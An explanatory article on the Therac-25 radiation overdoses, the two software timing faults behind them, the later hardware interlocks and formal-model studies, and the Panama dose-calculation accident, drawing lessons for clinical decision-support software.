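# Lessons from the Therac-25 and other software accidents for clinical decision-support systems

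## The Therac-25, its six overdoses, and software that advises clinicians

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine that Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company, brought to market in late 1982. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada, and at least two of them died as a result. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), by Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, reconstructed the events and became a standard reference on software safety.

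The factors they listed went well beyond a programming mistake. AECL had no procedure for following up every reported incident. It trusted the software enough to leave out hardware protection, so a single software error could cause an accident. Its software engineering was presumably below an acceptable standard, and its risk estimates were unrealistic. None of these weaknesses is specific to radiation machines. They could also occur in the software hospitals now use to advise doctors and nurses about individual patients, although advice affects patients through clinicians' decisions rather than directly, as a beam does.

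### Electrons, X-rays and the turntable

A medical linear accelerator speeds up electrons to make a high-energy beam that destroys tumors. The machine can aim the electrons directly at a shallow tumor. The teaching page *How a Medical Linear Accelerator Works* explains that electrons spread out quickly in tissue and do not get far. For deeper tumors, the machine turns the electron beam into X-rays, which penetrate further.

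The raw beam is dangerous to living tissue because it is narrow and concentrated. In the Therac-25's electron mode, scanning magnets swept the beam across the treatment area to spread it to a safe strength. The computer set the beam's energy, from 5 to 25 million electron volts (MeV), and its current, the number of electrons arriving per second.

X-ray mode ran at a fixed 25 MeV and, according to Leveson and Turner, needed some 100 times the current of electron mode. The extra current made up for two losses. The electrons struck a metal target to produce X-rays, which is an inefficient conversion. The X-rays then passed through a flattener, a cone-shaped piece of metal that evened out the dose across the field but absorbed a large part of the beam.

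A modern experiment gives an idea of the dose rate that current can produce without the target and flattener in the beam. *Dosimetry with a clinical linac adapted to FLASH electron beams* (Szpala, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a retired hospital accelerator adapted to deliver extremely high dose rates for laboratory research. The researchers chose its X-ray mode, because the current there is much higher, then pulled back the target and put a thin scattering foil where the flattener had been. The average dose rate reached 20,000 grays per second, against about 0.2 in ordinary treatment. (One gray equals 100 rads, the unit of absorbed dose used in the 1980s.) They measured that peak inside the head of the machine, much closer to the source than any patient would lie, so the gap at the treatment table would be smaller, though still enormous.

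On the Therac-25, a rotating turntable decided what stood between the beam and the patient. It had three working positions:

- For electron treatment, it brought the scanning magnets into the beam path, along with an ion chamber, the instrument that measures the dose.
- For X-ray treatment, it brought in the target, the flattener and a second ion chamber.
- In the "field light" position, it held a mirror that threw ordinary light onto the patient, so that the operator could check the aim. There was no ion chamber here, because nobody expected a beam.

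Three small switches reported the turntable's position to the computer. The computer both moved the turntable and checked where it was.

In safety engineering, a *hazard* is a state of a system that can lead to harm. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) gives wrong-site surgery and incorrect medication as hospital examples. The basic hazard of any machine with two modes like these is a beam at X-ray current without the target and flattener in front of it. An *interlock* is a device or rule that blocks a dangerous action unless set conditions hold, like the switch that keeps a microwave oven off while its door is open. Accelerator makers had traditionally used electromechanical interlocks to keep the beam off until the turntable was in the right place. In the Therac-25, AECL replaced many of them with software checks.

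### From the Therac-6 to the Therac-25

AECL had built two earlier machines with a French company, CGR. The Therac-6 produced only X-rays, at 6 MeV, and the Therac-20 produced X-rays or electrons at up to 20 MeV. Both were older CGR accelerators with a PDP-11 minicomputer added. The accelerators had been used clinically without a computer and could still run without one. They kept their standard hardware interlocks, and the computer mainly made them more convenient to operate.

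AECL folded the Therac-25's accelerating path back on itself, which made a powerful machine compact and cheaper to build. A clinic could buy one unit for both kinds of treatment. AECL also designed the machine for computer control from the outset. Because the computer could monitor the hardware, the company decided not to duplicate all the existing safety mechanisms. AECL installed eleven machines, five in the United States and six in Canada.

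One person wrote the software over several years in assembly language, which specifies the processor's instructions one by one. The program was developed from the Therac-6 software, which dated from 1972, and reused routines from the Therac-20. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know about the reused routines until a fault from the Therac-25 was also found in the Therac-20. The software accepted the prescription, set up the machine, and turned the beam on at the operator's command if its checks passed. It turned the beam off when the treatment ended or when it detected a malfunction.

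The Therac-25's software was good by an ordinary measure. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* (1995), an appendix to a textbook on system safety, that it worked tens of thousands of times before it overdosed anyone. AECL took that record as proof that the machine was safe. In Leveson's view, the company had confused *reliability*, which means doing what was specified time after time, with *safety*, which means not causing harm and depends on the surroundings. Leveson later illustrated the difference in *Safety-III* with a gun that fires every time someone pulls the trigger. It is safe in an empty desert when pointed away from the shooter, but unsafe in a crowded mall, though it is equally reliable in both places.

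The Therac machines are a clearer example than the gun. The software flaws that killed people on the Therac-25 were also in the Therac-20, where they hurt nobody because that machine's hardware stopped the beam. Leveson (2017) concludes from this in *The Therac-25*, a look back after thirty years, that software by itself is neither safe nor unsafe. Safety and reliability can even conflict. Wears and Leveson note in *Safeware*, an introduction to the subject for health care professionals, that sometimes the safest thing a computer can do is stop working.

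### The six overdoses

A typical single treatment delivers about 200 rads. The table follows Leveson and Turner's account.

| Date | Clinic | Prescribed dose | Estimated dose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 3, 1985 | Kennestone Regional Oncology Center, Marietta, Georgia | Not known in rads | One or two doses of 15,000–20,000 rads | Lost a breast and the use of her shoulder and arm; constant pain |
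| July 26, 1985 | Ontario Cancer Foundation, Hamilton, Ontario | Not known in rads | 13,000–17,000 rads | Died of cancer in November 1985; would otherwise have needed a hip replacement because of the overdose |
| December 1985 | Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital, Yakima, Washington | Not known in rads | No figure; probably much lower than in 1987 | Chronic skin ulcer and dead tissue; surgery and skin grafts; minor disability |
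| March 21, 1986 | East Texas Cancer Center, Tyler, Texas | 180 rads | 16,500–25,000 rads | Paralysis; died of complications of the overdose after five months |
| April 11, 1986 | East Texas Cancer Center, Tyler, Texas | Not known in rads | About 25,000 rads at the center of the field, in AECL's reconstruction | Brain injury; died of the overdose on May 1, 1986 |
| January 17, 1987 | Yakima Valley Memorial Hospital, Yakima, Washington | 86 rads, including 7 for two films to check position | 8,000–10,000 rads | Died in April 1987 of complications related to the overdose; already had terminal cancer |

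In the two cases with figures for both the prescribed and delivered doses, the patient received between 90 and 140 times the prescribed dose. A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it. Some of the patients survived doses many times larger because the overdoses hit only small areas of the body. In the March 1986 accident, the beam delivered the dose to a spot about a centimeter across in less than a second. The patient, at his ninth treatment, felt as if someone had poured hot coffee on his back. The physician who examined him saw intense reddening but suspected only an electric shock.

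All the dose figures are rough reconstructions. An ion chamber under-reads when radiation arrives too fast, and in these accidents the machine's own chambers saturated and indicated a low dose. Fritz Hager, the physicist at Tyler, had the same problem at first when he recreated the fault after the second accident there. He initially measured about 804 rads, then estimated more than 4,000 after extending the range of his measurements. AECL then measured 25,000 on its own machine. The dose also varied between machines. About 0.3 seconds passed before the beam shut off, and the number of pulses fired in that time depended on a start-up setting that the software adjusted differently on each unit.

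Counts of the deaths vary too, because several of the victims were already seriously ill. Four of the six patients had died by the end of April 1987, but an autopsy attributed the Hamilton patient's death to her cancer. Excluding her leaves three deaths, the count that best fits the causes of death Leveson and Turner report. One of those three, the last Yakima patient, also had terminal cancer, and his survivors argued in their lawsuit that the overdose had hastened his death. A stricter count that excluded anyone with another fatal illness on record would include only the two Tyler patients.

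### How the account was made

Nobody officially investigated the accidents. Leveson and Turner worked from lawsuits, depositions, letters, and the files of the American and Canadian regulators. They tried to include only what they could document from original sources, and they looked for more than one source for the more important facts. They also warned that the documents could be wrong.

The largest gap in the evidence is on the manufacturer's side. Leveson and Turner could not get detailed information about AECL's software development, management or quality control, and they inferred most of what they wrote on those subjects from correspondence and similar material. They learned about the program itself from paperwork about the accidents and the repairs. The programmer left AECL in 1986. Lawyers in one of the lawsuits tried to depose the programmer, but the parties settled first, and none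 of the AECL employees who testified could describe the programmer's training or experience. Leveson and Turner therefore qualified their charge of poor software engineering with the word "presumably" in the original article.

The evidence is also much better for some accidents than for others. At Kennestone someone had disabled the printout of treatment data, so no paper record of the dose existed, and no one investigated the case carefully at the time. The Tyler accidents are the best understood, thanks largely to Hager's persistence. Investigators traced those two and the second Yakima overdose to two software faults, both of which depended on split-second timing. No one can tell which fault caused the other three, though an official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thought the fault behind the second Yakima overdose had probably caused the one at Hamilton.

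Regulators from both countries read drafts of the article, as did referees who had apparently been closely involved in some of the accidents. Their review improved the detail, but some of the people checking the account had been involved in the events. On the whole, the article is strong on what the machine did and what AECL told its customers and the FDA, but weaker on why the company built the machine as it did.

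### Software that advises clinicians

Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians patient-specific alerts, risk scores, readings or recommendations. The simplest form is the **rule-based alert**. Experts write a condition and a message, and the software shows the message when the condition is met. For example, a doctor who prescribes a drug that interacts badly with one the patient already takes sees a warning before the order goes through.

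A **risk score** is a number that a statistical model computes from the patient's record, and it often triggers an alert when it passes a threshold. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a common target because early detection can save lives. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) built a more elaborate version for intensive care. When the physician selects a treatment plan, the screen shows the estimated risk that the patient will later need a second-line drug.

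An **image reader** analyzes a scan and marks what may be abnormal, such as a possible bleed on a CT image of the head. Some image readers also move urgent scans up the radiologist's list. A **language-model assistant** composes answers to questions asked in ordinary language. A physician might ask it how to adjust an antibiotic for someone with failing kidneys, or what else could explain a set of symptoms. Its outputs can vary far more than those of the other kinds because nobody has written them in advance.

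Sivaraman and colleagues reported that some AI decision aids had succeeded in hospitals, but that none of the machine-learning systems for recommending sepsis treatment had entered practice. Clinicians were concerned about bias, and the recommendations fitted badly with the way experts already made these decisions. Doctors also often complain that predictive alerts flag patients who are irrelevant or whom they are already watching.

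The main difference between the Therac-25 and most decision support is that the Therac-25 acted on the patient directly. Once the operator had pressed the key, the software switched on the beam, and the damage could be complete in under a second. Decision support usually acts through a clinician, who can check the advice against the patient and refuse it. In this respect, a computer-controlled insulin pump is more like the Therac-25 than a sepsis alert is.

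That is a real protection, and Wears and Leveson describe a night when something like it worked. The software in their case kept medication records and gave no advice, but its output also reached patients only through hospital staff. One Friday a nurse noticed that the drugs delivered for a patient did not match any order in the chart. They matched that day's printed medication record, but the previous day's printout was substantially different. Similar reports soon came from across the hospital. A faulty reload from a backup tape had corrupted the database, and the system showed no sign of it. Staff sent the drug carts back and rebuilt the deliveries by hand from the old printouts and the handwritten orders. As far as anyone knows, no patient came to serious harm.

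The nurse could catch the error because she had a second source of information that the faulty database had not affected. The Therac-25 also had a human in the loop, but the operator at Tyler in March 1986 had almost nothing to check the machine against. The console showed an underdose, the video monitor was unplugged, and the intercom was broken. Leveson and Turner argued that a manufacturer cannot expect operators to verify a machine without giving them some way to detect its errors.

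Clinicians who receive advice are usually better placed than that, since they can examine the patient and read the chart. But for some decisions, even these checks may not show whether the advice is good. In sepsis, fluids and the drugs that raise blood pressure can both help or harm, and clinicians cannot tell from guidelines what is best for every patient. Sivaraman and colleagues note that some choices lead to better survival than others, but that the physician cannot necessarily know which at the time. The physician may therefore find it hard to tell a bad recommendation from a good one.

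## How two software faults produced the overdoses

The Therac-25's program did several jobs at once. Every tenth of a second, a scheduler started a set of small programs called tasks. One task ran the treatment, another handled the keyboard, and another moved the turntable. The tasks communicated by writing values into shared memory. Leveson and Turner concluded from AECL's repair documents that nothing else really coordinated them. One task could change a value while another was still using it.

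Programs built this way are prone to *race conditions*, faults in which the result depends on the timing of events that the program does not control, such as an operator's keystrokes. Both faults that investigators found in the Therac-25 occurred only when an operator pressed certain keys at a particular moment.

### The edit at Tyler

When AECL first built the system, operators complained that entering a treatment took too long. Before installing the first machine, AECL changed the program so that pressing the return key copied a value already on file. An experienced operator could then finish a prescription by quickly pressing return several times.

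The same operator treated both Tyler patients. Both times, she typed "x" for X-rays when the prescription called for electrons, an easy slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, changed the "x" to "e", and pressed return until the cursor reached the command line at the bottom of the screen. The console displayed "beam ready", and she turned the beam on.

The keyboard task stored the operator's choice of mode and energy in a two-byte shared variable. The turntable task read the low byte and moved the turntable to match. A routine named Datent (for "data entry") read the high byte and used it to look up the beam settings in a table. The software appears not to have checked that the turntable and beam settings agreed.

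After sending out the beam settings, Datent called a routine named Magnet to set the bending magnets, which steer the beam. This took about eight seconds. Magnet in turn called Ptime, which waited while each magnet settled. In simplified form, the three routines worked like this:

```
Datent:
    look up the beam settings for this mode and energy
    send them to the hardware
    call Magnet
    if the mode or energy has changed: leave, and start again later
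    if data entry is complete: move on to Set-Up Test

Magnet:
    turn the magnet flag ON
    for each magnet:
        begin setting it
        call Ptime
        if the mode or energy has changed: leave

Ptime:
    until the waiting time is over:
        if the magnet flag is ON, look for edits
        if the mode or energy has changed: leave
    turn the magnet flag OFF        <-- too early
```

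Ptime looked for edits only while the magnet flag was on, and it turned the flag off at the end of its first run. Several magnets still had to be set, so Ptime ran several more times without looking for edits. The sequence at Tyler was therefore as follows:

1. The operator typed "x". Datent looked up the X-ray settings, sent them out and called Magnet.
2. She reached the command line, and the keyboard task recorded that data entry was complete.
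3. Ptime finished waiting for the first magnet and turned the flag off.
4. She went back, typed "e" and returned to the command line, all before the eight seconds were up. The keyboard task updated the shared variable, and the turntable task moved the turntable to the electron position.
5. Magnet finished without having detected the edit. Datent found data entry marked complete, moved on to the next phase and did not run again.

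The turntable was now set for electrons and the beam for X-rays. This mismatch is the basic hazard of a two-mode machine, because it leaves a beam at X-ray current with no target or flattener in its path.

The operator could not have known that the machine had not registered her edit. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (2013), a formal analysis of what people and machines can know about each other, emphasizes this point. Her screen showed the corrected entry, the shared variable contained it, and the interface gave her almost no information about the machine's internal state.

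This explanation comes from a description that AECL wrote for the FDA, and Leveson and Turner acknowledge that it leaves questions open. Datent checked for a changed mode after Magnet finished, and that check should have caught the edit unless it relied on Ptime having detected it first. The description also does not explain why a slow edit was safe, since a change made after Datent had exited would apparently have gone undetected too. Lecture notes from a computer systems course at NYU (2025) call their own reconstruction of the fault a "best guess" because of gaps like these. The evidence that the fault caused an overdose is stronger than the evidence for how each line of code behaved, because two teams reproduced the overdose on real machines.

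### How Hager reproduced it

After the first Tyler accident, two AECL engineers spent a day testing the machine and could not reproduce the error message that the operator had reported. One of them reportedly said that the machine could not overdose a patient. AECL suggested an electrical fault, but an independent engineering firm found none, so the clinic put the machine back into service on April 7, 1986, four days before the second overdose.

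This time Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, took the machine out of use and began his own investigation. The operator remembered exactly what she had done, so the two of them repeated her steps at the console and, after much effort, got the same error message. Whether the error appeared depended on how fast they edited the prescription. Hager had to practice before he could type quickly enough to trigger the fault at will.

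An AECL engineer called the next day to say he could not reproduce the error. Hager explained that the keystrokes had to be fast, and AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine. A tester who stopped to check each entry would have taken longer than eight seconds and found nothing wrong. The clinic had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first accident, and the operator's typing had become faster with experience, which made the accident more likely.

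Ordinary testing is a poor way to find such faults because the number of possible orderings grows quickly with the number of steps. Two tasks of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways. *Mechanized Metatheory of Forward Reasoning for End-to-End Linearizability Proofs* (2025) cites the Therac-25 as one example in arguing that conventional tests can rarely rule out race conditions. By 1987, Ed Miller, the FDA official who handled the case, thought testing was unlikely to reveal every error that depends on an operator acting at a precise moment.

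### The counter at Yakima

The second fault appeared at Yakima on January 17, 1987. After taking two low-dose films to check the patient's position, the operator went into the treatment room and used a hand control to turn the turntable to the field-light position, which put a mirror in the beam's path. To continue, he had to give a "set" command, either with a button on the hand control or by typing it at the console, though it is unclear which he did. The command should have moved the turntable back for treatment. The console displayed "beam ready", and he turned the beam on with the mirror still in place.

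While the machine waited for an operator to finish setting up, a routine named Set-Up Test ran again and again, several hundred times per setup. It used a shared variable, Class3, to signal that the turntable's position needed checking:

```
Set-Up Test, on every pass:
    add 1 to Class3
    if there is no fault on record: allow treatment

Housekeeping task:
    if Class3 is not 0:
        check the turntable
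        if it is out of position: record a fault
```

Class3 was one byte long, so it could hold only values from 0 to 255, and adding 1 to 255 returned it to 0. The housekeeping task therefore skipped the turntable check on every 256th pass. The operator at Yakima gave the "set" command during one of these passes. With no fault recorded, the software turned on the full 25 MeV beam with no target in place and no scanning, though the mirror scattered some of the beam.

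Class3 needed only two values, "check" and "do not check", so the program did not have to increment it. The notes from NYU suggest the program likely incremented it because the PDP-11 had an instruction that added one to a byte, which presumably took less memory than storing a fixed value.

Nobody could reproduce this overdose by operating the machine. The best physical clue was a film the operator had forgotten to remove from under the patient. The hospital's physicist exposed another film with the turntable in the field-light position, and the two films appeared to match. AECL spent a week checking the hardware, decided that hardware alone was probably not to blame, and then found the flaw in the code.

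The fault was hard to catch because even the steps that could trigger it rarely did. Suppose an operator gives the "set" command while the turntable is in the field-light position, and the command is equally likely to fall on any of the 256 passes. The chance of hitting the unchecked pass is 1 in 256, or about 0.4 percent. Over *n* such uses, the chance of hitting it at least once is 1 − (255/256)^*n*, which is about 32 percent for 100 uses and 50 percent for 177. A tester who knew the steps but not the timing would have to repeat them 766 times for a 95 percent chance of seeing the fault at least once.

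These numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of the real risk. They hold only if the timing is random, each use is independent of the others, and nothing else stops the beam. They also count only "exposed" uses, in which the turntable is out of position when the operator gives the command. At 1 in 256, ten thousand exposed uses would lead to about 39 unchecked beams, but the Therac-25 had worked tens of thousands of times before its first overdose. So either most treatments were not exposed, or the vulnerable moment was narrower than one full pass.

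### The repairs, and the faults that remained

AECL's first remedy for the Tyler fault was to disable the cursor-up key. On April 15, 1986, it told clinics to remove the key's cap and tape the switch contacts open. An operator who made a mistake would then have to reset the machine and enter the whole prescription again.

For the permanent repair, AECL moved the instruction that turned off the magnet flag from the end of Ptime to the end of Magnet, so that the program would look for edits during the whole eight seconds. The program had also recorded data entry as complete once the cursor reached the command line, even if the operator had since moved it away. AECL added a variable to show when the cursor was somewhere else, and Datent then treated data entry as unfinished.

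Confirming that the repair worked was also difficult. In 1987 an FDA reviewer found that AECL's test results, as written, showed that changing the beam type and energy had no effect, which would mean the repair had failed. AECL's quality assurance manager replied that a technician had filled in the form incorrectly, and said that he and others had seen the machine work properly.

The Yakima repair was simpler. Set-Up Test now gave Class3 a fixed value other than zero on every pass instead of adding to it.

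Leveson and Turner did not think repairs like these could make the machine safe. "There is always another software bug," they wrote. Almost any complex program will do something unexpected under some conditions, so removing the fault behind one accident gives little assurance that there will not be another. They thought the coding errors mattered less than the unsafe design of the software as a whole and of a machine that relied on software for its safety.

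In February 1987 the FDA listed two further software problems in the Therac-25 that could expose patients to unnecessary or accidental radiation. If an operator typed "B" for "beam on" and then tried to edit the prescription before pressing return, some of the editing keys acted as a return and started the beam. If the prescribed dose was below a certain value, the program substituted values from a "phantom table" without telling the operator. AECL had also found a "cursor up" problem in the machine's service mode at two clinics in 1985, and thought it had fixed the problem. Nobody knows whether it was related to the Tyler accidents.

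Another danger was repairing the wrong thing. Investigators never established what caused the overdoses at Kennestone and Hamilton or the first one at Yakima. After the Hamilton overdose, AECL suspected one of the small switches that reported the turntable's position and changed the switch system, although it could not make the switch fail. Yakima's machine received the change in September 1985, and both overdoses there happened later. *The Therac-25 Incidents*, an account on a university physics site, concludes that fixing each software flaw as it was found did not solve the device's safety problems.

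The NYU notes argue that a single check that all the settings were consistent, made just before the beam came on, would have prevented these errors. That is plausible, but at Tyler the check would have had to read the settings actually sent to the beam hardware. The shared variable already held the corrected entry and agreed with the turntable, so comparing those two would have revealed no error. At Yakima, the software did check the turntable, but a fault elsewhere in the program switched that check off. The notes therefore also recommend hardware interlocks, like those that made the Tyler fault harmless on the Therac-20.

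### Formal models of the machine

*Model checking* uses a simplified description of a system to try everything the system can do, whereas testing tries only some of it. An engineer writes down the system's possible states, the steps between them, and a rule the system must never break. A checking program then explores every reachable state and either confirms the rule or gives a sequence of steps that breaks it. Researchers have used the Therac-25 several times to try out such methods.

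Zhang, Garlan and Kang (2020) modeled a similar machine in *A Behavioral Notion of Robustness for Software Systems*. Their model included the operator's interface, the beam, and a device that had to be in place to weaken the beam in X-ray mode. The model was safe when the operator chose a mode, confirmed it and fired, but not when the operator could press any key that the interface accepted. The dangerous sequence was X, Up, E, Enter, B, the same order of correction as at Tyler. In a redesigned version, the interface refused the "B" until the beam had finished changing modes, which made the sequence harmless.

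The ordinary check had passed because the model's operator never made a mistake. *Safe Environmental Envelopes of Discrete Systems* (Meira-Góes, Dardik and colleagues, 2023) also started with an operator who followed the correct procedure. It then computed which extra keystrokes the machine could tolerate before it fired an X-ray beam without the flattener. The paper's model of the Therac-20, which included the interlocks, tolerated strictly more than its model of the Therac-25. Changing the modeled Therac-25 software to block the keyboard until the turntable was in place made the two models equally tolerant.

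The number of possible combinations of mistakes grows very quickly, and most of them could never happen. In *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026) tried to narrow the search with language models. They reused the 2023 model, in which the operator's work has four stages and four possible keys, giving 64 conceivable steps from one stage to another. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled nine of these steps as realistic departures from the procedure, and a conventional program then checked every combination of the nine. The program found that pressing Enter repeatedly was safe, but choosing electron mode and then choosing a mode again was unsafe.

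Shih and colleagues describe this weakness as the exact race condition behind the real accidents, but it differs in both direction and mechanism. Their unsafe sequence goes from electrons to X-rays, whereas the Tyler operator went from X-rays to electrons. In the 2023 model, which they reused, the beam switches to X-rays before the flattener has arrived, so an operator who waited would be safe. By AECL's account, the real machine kept the old beam settings because Datent had finished and would not run again, so waiting would not have helped at Tyler. Blocking the keyboard until the turntable arrived would not have helped either, since the turntable had gone where the corrected entry sent it.

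These models omit the Yakima fault. The turntable in the 2023 model has only two positions, neither of them the field light, and the model has no one-byte Class3 counter to overflow. A model checker could easily find the fault if the model included the counter, but the modeler would first have to think of including it.

The checker in Shih and colleagues' method examines only the mistaken steps that a language model proposes, so it misses any dangerous keystroke the model leaves out. For the same machine, GPT-5.2 proposed nine steps and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed 21, with only six in common. The researchers judged six of GPT-5.2's steps and eight of Claude's to be physically feasible.

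Within a model, though, exhaustive search is very good at finding the kind of fault that AECL's engineers missed. *UPPAAi* (2026) connects a language model to a model checker and tests the pair on a standard method for letting several processes take turns with a shared variable. Changing one comparison from "greater than" to "greater than or equal to" allowed two processes to collide, but only at a single instant that random simulation would rarely hit. The checker found a six-step route to it in 0.007 seconds. It also showed that the language model had wrongly predicted collisions from a different change, which could leave the processes stuck but never let two of them collide.

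Engineers can also guard against a model that no longer matches the program. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a model with 291 reachable states, all of which the checker examined. Its developers replayed records of the real system's behavior through the model, and any mismatch stopped the next release. They also deliberately broke the model in several ways to confirm that the checker would detect the errors. But the result covers only the logic that coordinates the system, because the learned part, which produces a score, lies outside the model. The same would be true of a sepsis predictor or a language-model assistant. A checker could establish that the software always fetches the latest laboratory result before it computes a score, but not that the score is right.

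Even that narrower assurance would be useful in a hospital, where decision-support software reads records that other programs are updating. A dosing tool that ran halfway through an update could read a patient's new weight and old kidney result. Its recommendation would look normal, just as the corrected entry did on the screen at Tyler. Nobody knows how often errors like this happen. *Analyzing Healthcare Interoperability Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that no earlier study had formally modeled or detected race conditions in systems built on HL7 or FHIR, the main standards for exchanging hospital records. The paper presents itself as the founding work of a new field, so its account of earlier research may be biased. If it is right, the lack of reported cases is weak evidence of safety, because nobody had looked for them in this way.

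## Independent protection, and what happens without it

The Therac-25 still needed a safeguard that would work when the software was wrong, however many faults AECL repaired. The older Therac-20 had such safeguards and the same editing fault that caused the Tyler overdoses, so comparing the two machines gives a fair idea of how much the safeguards helped.

### Blown fuses in Chicago

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, the physicist at a University of Chicago radiation therapy center, wanted to know whether his Therac-20 could fail the same way. At first he could not reproduce the error. Two months later he found the answer in a nuisance the center had had since it acquired the machine. The center taught students on the Therac-20, and whenever a new class started, fuses blew and breakers tripped, shutting the machine down. This could happen three times a week and then not again for months.

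New students make many different mistakes and correct them in ways that an experienced operator would not. Leveson and Turner report that Borger tried various editing sequences on the Therac-20, found that certain ones were associated with the blown fuses, and traced the problem to the same fault as in the Therac-25. When this fault occurred on the Therac-20, separate circuits that monitored the scanning that spreads the electron beam kept the beam from turning on. These circuits did not use the prescription, the cursor position or any of the program's shared variables, so errors in those could not affect them.

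The two machines differed in other ways too, but the circuits' role is hard to dispute because the fuses blew during the same editing sequences that triggered the fault. Good protection can also make a fault easier to overlook. The blown fuses were signs of a dangerous fault in code that AECL had reused in the Therac-25, but they looked like an electrical annoyance because nobody was hurt.

A software error in the Therac-20 could harm a patient only if a protective circuit was also broken, whereas in the Therac-25 the software error was enough. This made the Therac-25's software a *single point of failure*, a component whose failure alone can cause an accident. Leveson and Turner write that designing any dangerous system this way violates basic engineering principles.

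The Therac-25's program contained many checks, but they ran on the same computer and shared the same memory. At Yakima, this allowed a counter in one routine to switch off the turntable check. For this reason Leveson and Turner say engineers should treat software as a single component, however many checks it contains. They add that hardware usually fails in fewer ways than software, which makes it easier to guard against.

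Leveson found in 2017 that engineers were still replacing hardware interlocks with software in medical devices, aircraft and nuclear plants. Where hardware backups remained, software often controlled them. Such a backup can fail along with the program it is supposed to guard against, even though it may look separate on a diagram.

### What AECL finally added

People had asked AECL for independent protection well before the Tyler accidents. In September 1985 a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended a device to verify the turntable's position without the computer. The Canadian regulator asked for one in November, and the clinic's lawyer asked again in January 1986, citing four incidents with the turntable at Hamilton. AECL did not install the device, and four of the six overdoses happened after the consultant's report.

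Some clinics built their own protection. Vancouver added an interlock that checked the current from the electron gun. AECL called it redundant, but the other users disagreed, with good reason. The Tyler beam was lethal because its current was meant for X-rays, and checking the turntable's position alone would not have revealed that.

AECL sent the FDA a first corrective action plan in June 1986 and a fifth and final revision in July 1987. In between came the second Yakima overdose. The FDA then declared that the turntable needed a hardware interlock and had AECL advise clinics to stop routine treatment, advice that stood until August 1987. The main protections outside the program's control were these:

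- **Single-pulse shutdown.** The machine had previously needed three high readings in a row before it cut the beam, which took about 0.3 seconds. A new circuit stopped the beam after a single high pulse, without going through the software.
- **Turntable potentiometer.** This sensor's electrical signal varies with the turntable's angle. It gave operators a visible reading of the exact position, separate from the three switches that the computer relied on.
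- **Turntable interlocks.** A hardware circuit kept the beam off when the turntable was in the field-light position or between positions. A further interlock, connected to the bending magnet, ensured that the target and flattener were in place for X-rays.
- **Scanning and energy interlocks.** A later safety analysis could not establish that the software controlling these two functions was reliable, so AECL planned computer-independent backups for both, to be in place by mid-1989.

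With the scanning interlock, AECL was putting back a kind of protection that the Therac-20 had had all along.

Each safeguard could miss some failures. The single-pulse circuit relied on ion chambers mounted on the turntable, and the field-light position had none. The circuit would probably have had little to measure in the second Yakima accident, when the turntable was in that position, whereas a turntable interlock would have kept the beam off. At Tyler, a position check would have found nothing wrong, but a pulse monitor could have detected the dangerous beam. The Halifax clinic addressed the circuit's limitation by installing an ion chamber that did not move with the turntable.

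AECL's quality assurance manager said that the changes planned after Tyler, not yet installed, would have prevented the second Yakima overdose. That is doubtful, because the FDA demanded the hardware turntable interlock only after that accident, as an addition to the plan. Once the work was approved, Ed Miller of the FDA said more cautiously that he could not say every software problem was gone, but he was confident that the new hardware and software protections would prevent catastrophic results.

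### Panama: a calculation nobody repeated

In the Panama accident of 2000 and 2001, the software calculated how long to leave the radiation beam on, and hospital staff carried out the treatment. This makes the case much closer to clinical decision support than the Therac-25, whose software controlled the beam itself.

The National Oncology Institute in Panama City treated cancer with a cobalt machine. Staff placed shielding blocks in the beam to protect healthy tissue, and a physicist traced the outline of each block into a treatment-planning program made by the American company Multidata. When the program was set to map the dose inside the body, it accepted at most four blocks, but one oncologist wanted five. For a time the physicists left the smallest block out of the calculation, which made the dose a few percent too low. In August 2000 they found that they could enter several blocks as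 a single shape by tracing all the inner edges in one loop and all the outer edges in another.

Experts sent by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tested the program. The IAEA's *Investigation of an Accidental Exposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Panama* (2001) found that the treatment time was essentially correct if the two loops were traced in opposite directions, but about twice as long as it should have been if they were traced in the same direction. The program gave no warning, and it drew the same picture of the blocks as it did for correct entries. The manual did not explain precisely how to trace the loops.

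The institute did have checks. A second physicist signed each patient's chart, but checked only that the numbers matched the printout. When several patients developed unusually long-lasting diarrhea in November 2000, the oncologists asked the physicists to review the treatment plans. The physicists found nothing wrong because they again assumed that the computer's figures were right.

Outside checks missed the error too. A postal test of the cobalt machine in August 2000 was satisfactory. In February 2001, while the overdoses were going on, auditors had the program calculate treatment times, irradiated a tank of water for those times, and measured the dose. The results agreed to within 2.1 percent. But the auditors did not know about the new way of entering blocks, and they tested nothing more complicated than a field with one block.

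Some of these checks were independent, in that outsiders carried them out with their own instruments, but none covered the step that had gone wrong. The IAEA recommended that someone calculate the treatment time by hand for every patient before the first session, and encouraged hospitals to place radiation detectors on patients during treatment.

Either measure could have limited the harm, because radiotherapy of this kind takes weeks. Suppose a patient is due 50 grays in 25 sessions of 2 grays. If the first session delivers twice the intended dose and a detector reveals it, the patient has received 2 grays too much. If the remaining sessions deliver the intended dose, the total is 4 percent too high, within the usual tolerance of 5 percent.

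Independent calculation exposed the error once people outside the institute tried it. *Overexposure of radiation therapy patients in Panama* (Borrás, 2006) describes how physicists at the Pan American Health Organization recalculated the doses by hand from the patients' charts. Experts from a Houston cancer center repeated two cases on a different planning system and confirmed the result. The investigators already had reason to suspect a problem, but a routine hand calculation would have used much the same information.

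Borrás, who led the Pan American Health Organization's investigation, reports that the 28 overexposed patients received 10 to 105 percent more than the prescribed dose. By September 2005, 23 of them had died, at least 18 from the effects of radiation. The FDA saw no sign that the cobalt machine itself had malfunctioned.

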